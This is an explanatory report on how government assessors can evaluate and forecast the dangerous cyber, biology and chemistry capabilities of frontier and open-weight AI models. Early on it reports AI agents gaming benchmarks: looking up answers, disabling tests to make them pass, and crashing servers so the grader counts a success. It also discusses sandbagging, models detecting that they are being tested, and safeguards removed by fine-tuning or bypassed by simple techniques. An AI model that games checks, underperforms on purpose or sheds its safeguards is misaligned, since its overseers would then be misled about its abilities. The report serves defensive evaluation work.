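| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
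| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are small, but their importance depends on how often the model succeeds honestly. If a model appeared to succeed in 20% of runs, but succeeded by cheating in 4.8% of all runs, nearly a quarter of its apparent successes would be false. On a task that no model has completed before, one false success could change the conclusion. The rates come from models at least a year old, and Hamin and Edelman expect models that are better at solving problems to find new ways to cheat.

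Judging whether a cheat matters for misuse partly requires domain expertise. Crashing a server is much less than taking control of it, but a crash may be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a water company's billing system. A real attacker would also search the internet, but searching should be discounted on Cybench because people publish walkthroughs for well-known puzzles, and nobody has published one for the plant an attacker has chosen.

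Hamin and Edelman suggest closing the loopholes, stating the rules in the prompt, and agreeing for each benchmark on what an agent may use. They also recommend reviewing transcripts with the help of AI tools, which need testing too. UK AISI revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by running it on examples people had already identified. UK AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. A security engineer could spot a crashed server in a transcript without knowing much about AI, but building a monitor that checks thousands of transcripts, and knowing what it is likely to miss, takes machine learning expertise.

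### Tasks that do not match the threat

A model can pass a test without cheating and still be of little use to an attacker. A hacking puzzle normally contains a deliberately planted flaw that the solver knows exists, whereas a real network may have no usable flaw and its owner may be watching.

One way to check whether a test measures the intended skill is to give it to people. If second-year chemistry students do as well as experienced synthetic chemists, the test does not measure the skill that separates them. Domain experts are essential for this check, but their sense of what is difficult may not carry over to models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, used the results of 22 frontier models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions.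 According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the document, the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had chosen. Perhaps people and models find different questions hard, or perhaps the labels were wrong even for people.

An agency that relies on its chemists to rank questions from easy to dangerous could misread the results. It would do better to try the questions on several models first.

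### How far a score applies beyond the test

AI 800-3, which is mainly about statistics, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions from which the test questions might have been drawn. An official who asks whether a model can help with toxins usually wants to know its generalized accuracy.

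Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the model always solves 50 of them and never solves the other 50. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, and running the test again will give the same result. But a different 100 questions might have included more that it can solve. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval for the model's generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy across that whole pool, runs from about 40% to 60%.

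In general, let n be the number of questions and k the number of attempts at each. Let V be the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and W the average variance between attempts at the same question. The standard errors are then:

Benchmark accuracy: √(W / nk)

Generalized accuracy: √(V / n + W / nk)

More attempts at each question reduce only the terms containing W. In the example, W is zero and V is 0.25, so even a thousand attempts per question would not narrow the 40–60% range. Narrowing it to 45–55% would take nearly 400 questions. This is awkward for classified tests, where only a few cleared experts may be able to write the questions.

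Evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √n and report the result without saying which accuracy they mean. This method is valid for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on such questions in general, but it overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy even when the same data are too weak to show that one has higher generalized accuracy.

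Keller and colleagues also demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the model has an ability a, each question has a difficulty d, and the chance of success p follows from the difference between them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 12% chance when the difficulty is two units higher. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a wider population and estimates them together with the models' abilities. It often gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

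Asking each question several times can also reveal differences between tests with the same average score. In one comparison, models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", a set of logic problems. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question but were more consistent when a model repeated the same question, so an attacker gains less from retrying problems like those.

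None of this corrects a biased set of questions. If every question comes from textbooks, a narrow confidence interval gives a precise estimate only of how well the model answers textbook questions.

### Designing an uplift study

The most basic way a human uplift study can mislead is by having too few participants. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a laboratory task without the model and 20% can with it. A trial needs about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 in each group, the expected result is two successes without the model and four with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agency that reported "no significant uplift" from the smaller trial would have learned very little about whether the model doubles a novice's chance of success.

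Participants' own opinions are a poor substitute for measured results. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the reason for measuring outcomes still applies.

Other problems are specific to AI. Members of the comparison group may secretly use a model at home. The company may update the model halfway through the trial, so early and late participants use different products. Some participants will be much better than others at getting help from the model, and a trial of beginners may understate what a practised user would gain. Paskov and colleagues describe some emerging remedies, including standard libraries of tasks and infrastructure that tracks versions. Someone on the team has to know which changes to a model or its settings could affect the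 result.

NIST is taking comments on its draft guidance for uplift studies, SP 2400-801, until 22 February 2027. Researchers have also proposed a framework, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, with five principles and 33 guidelines drawn from fields including medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. The principles cover validity, transparency, repeatability and verification, and each guideline includes a rationale, instructions and supporting evidence.

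### What weapons scientists already know

Experimental scientists at a weapons laboratory have much of the necessary training. A chemist who runs a blank sample to detect contamination will immediately understand why testers should run a known solution through a new environment. These scientists routinely use calibration, control groups and error bars, and they distinguish random from systematic error. Nuclear weapons scientists also have long experience with substitutes for full tests. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its laboratories judge the stockpile from simulations and partial experiments. Many of the laboratories' statisticians would be familiar with the mixed models in AI 800-3.

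They are less likely to know how a language model can produce a misleading result. Unlike a pressure gauge, a model can detect that it is being tested or look up the expected answer. A physicist could learn the list of faults from a document, but would still need to read many transcripts to recognise them, and there is no settled manual to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced another draft in early 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Uplift trials also require experience in recruiting participants, making sure they follow the rules and obtaining ethical approval. Military medical researchers do this work regularly, but most weapons physicists have never done it.

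## Judging what a model could do after fine-tuning

Suppose the weapons laboratory has ruled out refusals, faults and sandbagging, and concludes that the new model can't solve the toxin problems. That conclusion applies only to the version it tested. If the developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, other people can train the model further. The assessors then have to judge what the model could do after that training, who could carry it out and how much it would cost.

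### What fine-tuning can change

An attacker might fine-tune a model to stop it refusing, or to make it better at the harmful task. Ending refusals is cheap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Researchers who try to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning often report that their methods withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. But when other teams attack these safeguards, even the best last only several hundred steps (a step is one small update to the weights). Even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

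Adding an ability usually takes more resources, because the attacker needs suitable data, computing power and people who know how to train models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the people who might use or alter an open-weight model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on tools and tricks that others have published. Skilled developers can do limited fine-tuning on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, which develops the open-weight GLM models and so has an interest in the rules for releasing them.

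A professional team can remove a model's refusals and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Assessors therefore can't assume that a lone poisoner who couldn't fine-tune a model himself will never have a fine-tuned one. Models with added abilities are less likely to be shared this way, since a state that trained one for its own weapons programme would have good reason to keep it secret.

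When a company sells fine-tuning as a service, it keeps the weights, can inspect the customer's training data and can close the customer's account. But Tse and colleagues note that customers can override a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem. An assessor therefore has to test the company's screening as well as the model, by submitting the kinds of training jobs a hostile customer would.

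### Estimating the worst case

Evaluators first assume an adversary with a certain budget, data and skill. They then train the model in a secure setting as that adversary might, repeat the misuse tests, and compare the results with those of models the adversary could already get. Tse and colleagues call such tests necessary before an open-weight release.

Choosing the fine-tuning data takes domain knowledge. A lone poisoner has textbooks and published papers, while a state weapons programme may have decades of laboratory records, including unpublished records of failed experiments. Domain experts also have to check the fine-tuned model's answers, because training can make answers about a procedure sound more fluent and confident without making them more accurate.

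Running the training takes machine learning expertise. If the team stops too early, it underestimates what the model could learn. If it continues too long, the model may memorise the training problems and get worse at new ones. A common safeguard is to keep some problems out of the training and stop when the model's score on them no longer improves. The team also has to check that removing the model's refusals has not damaged its general ability, which would make it look less dangerous than it is.

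If the score hardly rises, either the model can't easily learn the skill or the team trained it badly. The team can check by using the same procedure to teach the model a harmless skill of similar difficulty. If that fails too, the procedure is probably at fault. Outside attackers often break safeguards that the inventors tried and failed to break, which suggests that poor technique is a common problem. Casper and colleagues add that results can depend heavily on technical choices in the training, and that a safeguard may hold against one kind of modification and fail against another.

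The best score one team achieves with a modified model is only a lower bound on what a better team could achieve, though it is usually much more useful than the released model's score. Tse and colleagues therefore seem too generous when they say that tests on modified models give a "tighter" upper bound on the danger than ordinary tests do.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most detailed public example is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before the release whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological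 abilities of open models.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary that could not build a comparable model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on computing, collect specialist data and use reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI's researchers played this adversary using the company's own training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking tasks with a command line.

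In biology, the effect of fine-tuning varied by test. On long-form questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version beat an approximate expert baseline of 20%. Much of this gain came from the model no longer refusing. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned model still fell short of experts, although the researchers had created training data to address that weakness. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3, a closed model that the company had rated below High, but it scored lower than o3 on the others. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well on them as o3, and three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

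Training the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions raised its score on a separate set of professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. No version of the model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Other training and sampling methods added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They give two reasons why the training helped so little. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Also, most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too soon, which training on puzzles did not fix.

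OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area, and the company released gpt-oss. Poor technique is less likely to explain this result than it would be for most teams, because OpenAI trains frontier models. But the company was testing its own product and wanted to release it. Its hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software, which a capable attacker would most want to find, and its scaffolds were simple. Most of the biology tests were harmless substitutes for the real steps.

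The comparison with other open-weight models has a different bias, because the researchers did not fine-tune those models. They therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with them, and gpt-oss probably added less to the existing danger than the scores suggest. The researchers also caution against relying only on such comparisons. If each new open-weight model is slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of acceptable releases can still end at a dangerous level.

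Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release, although most of the work they reviewed dates from 2025 or earlier.

### How much further training added to GLM-5.3

A more recent case suggests that OpenAI's small gain in hacking was specific to its model and methods. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the two share a base model and that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training.

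GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Japan's AI Safety Institute also rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice GLM-5.2's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

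Z.ai was improving a product, not simulating an attacker, and it knew how it had trained the original model. Very few others could have matched its data, computing power and skill. But GLM-5.2's weights were public throughout, and a state with a strong AI industry might have achieved a similar result. An accurate test of GLM-5.2 as released would have produced less than half the score that the model achieved with further training within about two months.

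Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Stronger safeguards would have delayed unskilled users more than professional teams, who could remove them by fine-tuning the model.

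### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to stop a model from learning dangerous material. Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a very large collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of this collection before training. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. The resulting models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, says filtering is ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, but warns that a filtered model may also lack some useful abilities.

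A low score is more reassuring to an assessor when the model's training data was filtered than when the model was trained to refuse, because an attacker has to teach the filtered model the missing knowledge instead of getting it to stop refusing. How much harder that is depends on whether the attacker can get the right training data. The computing costs little, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether getting the data would be a serious obstacle.

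The attacker may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when they gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. Assessors should therefore test a filtered model with a search tool and with the documents their chosen adversary is likely to have. This again takes domain knowledge.

An assessor can't conclude that a model lacks dangerous knowledge just because its developer filtered the training data. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology-related collections by about half. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not had the same cuts. Removing the text of whole scientific fields seems to work better than removing narrow topics. It is unclear whether filtering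 can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models

CAISI has assessed several leading Chinese models after or shortly before their developers published the weights. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights, ran the model on CAISI's cloud servers, and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check their setup. CAISI (2026) used a similar check for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the leading US models, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's tests included private questions that the model was unlikely to have seen in training. The third assessment in the table below is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot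 AI.

| Model and date of report | Hacking result | For comparison | Modified version tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 32% of hacking puzzles (estimated from a subset) | GPT-5.5: 71% | None reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 21% on ExploitBench | Claude Mythos Preview: 57% | None with the model's own safeguards removed |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 32% on ExploitBench | GLM-5.2: 24% in this assessment | None reported |

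Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3's weights when UK AISI and CAISI reported their results. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That finding does not show whether CAISI also tested a modified version.

These assessments are useful for the comparison step because they show what attackers can already download. UK AISI separately estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. But these assessments mostly measure models as released. CAISI acknowledges this for GLM-5.2, describing its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

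For hacking, removing GLM-5.2's refusals would probably have changed little, because it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. It matters more that CAISI did not train the model to hack better, since GLM-5.3 later showed that such training could make a large difference. For biology, CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the US models in the comparison. These results help assess safeguards that an attacker could remove, but they don't establish much about how much the model would help a weapons maker afterwards. Testing that would require a version without refusals and biologists who could check its answers.

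### Whether secret data gives the agencies an advantage

Security agencies could do some parts of a worst-case test better than anyone else. Their intelligence on foreign weapons programmes and criminal groups could help them choose a realistic budget and judge what data an adversary holds. They could also use the weapons laboratories' secure computers to train a model on classified records and see what a state with similar records might achieve. The NSA presumably has the examples of real, previously unknown software flaws that OpenAI's training data lacked.

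A model trained on a weapons laboratory's secret records might also do so well that officials overestimate the danger from a poisoner who has only public sources. A team would do better to train two versions, one on public data alone and one on the same data plus the secret records. The difference between their scores would show how much the secret records improve performance, provided the team trained both versions equally well. The second version would probably have to stay classified, because models can reproduce parts of their training data.

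Even with excellent data, a team with little experience of reinforcement learning might train the model poorly, see no improvement, and wrongly conclude that the model was safe. This kind of training is probably one of the hardest assessment skills for an agency to learn from documents, because the companies that do it best keep many of their methods private. OpenAI published only a general description of its procedure, partly to avoid helping attackers.

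The public studies described above come from OpenAI and from research groups that include UK AISI staff, so at least one civilian government body has people with relevant experience. As for the security agencies, Biden's memorandum instructed the Department of Energy to use fine-tuning "where appropriate" in its nuclear tests, which is evidence that officials saw the need, but not that anyone did the work or did it well. The results would normally be classified, so a lack of publications would not show that the agencies had done nothing. An agency could still let outside experts judge its technique, without revealing any weapons data, by publishing the budget it assumed an adversary would have, its rule for when to stop training and the outcome of its harmless control test.

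## Forecasting how fast models will gain dangerous abilities

Officials need forecasts as well as tests, because safeguards and defences take months to prepare. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. Replacing old encryption takes longer. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they are hurrying to replace it on their own systems, and even they expect to need until the first half of 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). A water company that starts work only when a model can break into its plant will probably finish too late.

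Forecasts can also be too alarming. Companies then spend money on defences they do not yet need, and may take the next warning less seriously.

### Benchmark trends and time horizons

The simplest method is to plot the best score on a benchmark against models' release dates, fit a line and extend it. This takes only published scores and some statistics. But a score cannot rise above 100%, and the real ceiling is often lower. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats 65% as the highest possible score on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, because the benchmark's creators think only 60–70% of its software flaws allow the required attack. A forecaster who did not know this might take scores levelling off near 65% as a sign that models had stopped improving.

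Time horizons avoid a fixed ceiling because they measure tasks in human working time. To calculate them, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log T

Here p is the model's chance of success, T is the time a person needs, and a and b are numbers estimated for that model. The 50% time horizon is the value of T at which p is 50%. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters extend them with this formula:

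H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 14 hours when testers finish their work, and officials then take nine months to publish the report. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 4.8-fold in those nine months, so the best model on publication day has a time horizon of about 67 hours.

The best public estimate of the doubling time, d, is about four months. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was seven months (METR, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives four months for METR's plot before its November update, and reports that some abilities have kept growing exponentially. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, reports that the UK government also estimates four months for hacking, down from eight.

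The current pace may be faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. The study did not rely on time horizons for this comparison, but if their growth has sped up as much, d could now be two or three months. The nine-month report would then be out by a factor of eight or more.

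The formula can also be turned round to give the time until models reach a chosen time horizon, H1:

t = d × log₂(H1 / H0)

Suppose security engineers judge that an attack on a water plant would take a skilled person 100 hours, and the best model's time horizon for hacking is 14 hours. If that horizon doubles every 4 months, models will reach 100 hours in about 11 months, compared with about 23 months if it doubles every 8.

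Poor elicitation also makes the forecast date too late. A team that used UK AISI's smaller token budget would start from a time horizon of about two hours instead of 14. Even with the right doubling time, it would expect the attack in about 23 months, but the attack would come after 11.

The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the time horizons. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of handling the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those human times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, an error that large would make the forecast date about five months earlier or later.

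Long tasks are the hardest to measure. In early 2026 METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks.

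Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. For models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take people two minutes. Moving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier range may make later growth look too certain.

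Critics also object that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR time horizons with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If both horizons doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean that performance on real work trailed the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

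His figures come from research work. Hacking is probably closer to the benchmark, because an agent can usually check whether a break-in succeeded. Models remain weaker at tasks where success has to be judged. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Time horizons for software are also of little use for predicting when a model could guide a novice through the laboratory steps of making a toxin.

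### Indices, computing power and private knowledge

A combined index puts many benchmarks on one scale. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of whole benchmarks together with the models' abilities, much as Keller and colleagues did with single questions. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI can add a new, harder benchmark to the scale as long as some of the models tested on it were also tested on older ones.

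A general index can hide differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put the newly released model at 166 overall, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but three points behind it in software engineering. A high score also doesn't guarantee practical skill. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

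Another approach predicts progress from how much computing power developers will have and how much their training methods will gain from it. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes a forecast of this kind that failed. There was a reasonable argument that much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs would bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Developers did scale up, but GPT-5's time horizon that month was about two and a quarter hours. At Greenblatt's estimated 2025 doubling time of 135 days, reaching eight hours would take about eight more months.

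Company staff can see whether a new training method is working long before outsiders can. They have also used the company's next model, which may already have an ability that others are trying to forecast. They share this knowledge selectively. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's evidence for a 2026 study. According to the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

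| Method | What it needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trend | Published scores and a benchmark that is not near its ceiling | Almost anyone |
| Time horizons | Tasks timed on skilled people, and well-elicited runs of each model | METR and UK AISI; others can reuse METR's public data |
| Combined index | Scores on many overlapping benchmarks | Epoch AI; others with statistical skill |
| Computing power and training methods | Estimates of computing power, and results of training experiments | Outsiders can estimate the first; companies hold most of the second |
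| Expert forecasts | People who follow the field closely, and a record of their past predictions | Companies, evaluators and independent forecasters |
| Private knowledge | Access to unreleased models and internal results | Companies and the few outsiders they admit |

### How Claude Mythos Preview compared with the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index to measure how far the model had departed from the trend. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was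 about three months ahead.

An official who had extended that line in March would have expected this level of skill around November. Nobody could have made exactly that forecast, because Epoch AI built the index later, partly from benchmarks released after the first comparisons of the two models. The size of the error still helps show how much margin a trend forecast needs.

Some observers thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives two reasons for this view, both of which take some knowledge of models to spot. Several published results came from an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic released. Scores on many of the benchmarks were also too close to the maximum to show a difference.

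It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding unknown flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

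The result also depends on which trend the forecaster uses. *Claude Mythos #3*, a blog post about Mythos Preview, describes Ramez Naam's argument that the model broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not the trend for all companies, because earlier Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's. Greenblatt disputes that this comparison means much. Anthropic had more direct evidence but considered the details too sensitive to publish. It gave external reviewers more information.

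Part of the surprise was probably due to inattention. UK AISI had tracked cyber abilities since 2023, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), one experienced flaw-hunter with early access says AI had been finding more bugs than his field could handle "for months if not years". This is a point in favour of domain experts, since people who use models to hunt for flaws every day may notice a change before it appears in any index.

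Wiblin points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that steady trends in capability do not rule out huge jumps in practical impact. A model that can complete only 31 steps of a 32-step attack may do little damage by itself, but a small improvement would let it finish. To know where such a threshold lies, forecasters need someone who understands the attack.

Officials also had to estimate when others would catch up. CSIS found that most assessments said China either already had similar abilities or would reach them in slightly less than a year. By August, four months after Mythos Preview was announced, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had almost matched Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench. The two scores may come from different setups and cover only one skill, but on that benchmark the estimates of nearly a year were much too long.

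### The 2026 cryptography findings

The NSA has broken foreign codes and protected American ones since it was founded, so it should be very hard to surprise in cryptography. A public sign of AI progress in the field came in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

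More serious findings stayed private for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

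On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had "disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses did not affect the newest encryption standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

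In these accounts, the NSA learned from AI companies how fast their models were progressing. The agency knows codes better than anyone else, but it could not have used that knowledge to predict what an unreleased model was about to find. Once the companies had reported the problem, the NSA could use its expertise to judge which systems were at risk. It issued a public warning sooner than the companies had anticipated, followed by specific guidance. But how much advance notice the NSA received depended on when the companies noticed the problem and decided to share it.

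The evidence has gaps, since the NSA may already have known about some of the weaknesses and would have had good reason to keep quiet. It also tests some unreleased models. And if progress was faster than the companies had expected, they had not forecast it accurately either, despite their machine learning expertise. None of the methods above could have predicted when these discoveries would happen, because nobody knew in advance whether a particular cipher had a hidden weakness. The companies' advantage was that they had the models and were testing them on cryptography.

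The government's public warnings were hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two notices from 2 December. In one, three bodies jointly reported no immediate and widespread threat, while in the other the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both could be right if the first describes the present and the second the next few years. A forecast with dates would have made this clear.

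The NSA cannot expect Chinese companies to report their progress, so it has to make its own forecast for their models. An intelligence agency could have an advantage here, because a reliable source inside a Chinese laboratory would give it private information that METR and Epoch AI are unlikely to get.

### Whether intelligence analysts can forecast AI

In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued an unusual joint warning about AI and cyberattacks, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months," as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. More than 100 companies gave a similar warning in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

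The Five Eyes warning was right about the direction, but arguably late. On 11 May, Google had already announced that it caught a major cybercrime group using AI to find a previously unknown software flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale. The warning's timeframe of "months" is also too vague to score. A more specific forecast would be easier to judge, such as a 70% chance that criminals will use a model to shut down a water plant by March 2027.

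The UK government's doubling time is more precise, and its revision suggests how far off earlier plans could have been. A doubling time of eight months implies 2.8-fold growth over a year, while one of four months implies eightfold growth. These examples are too few to show how well intelligence agencies forecast AI, and outsiders cannot check forecasts that remain classified.

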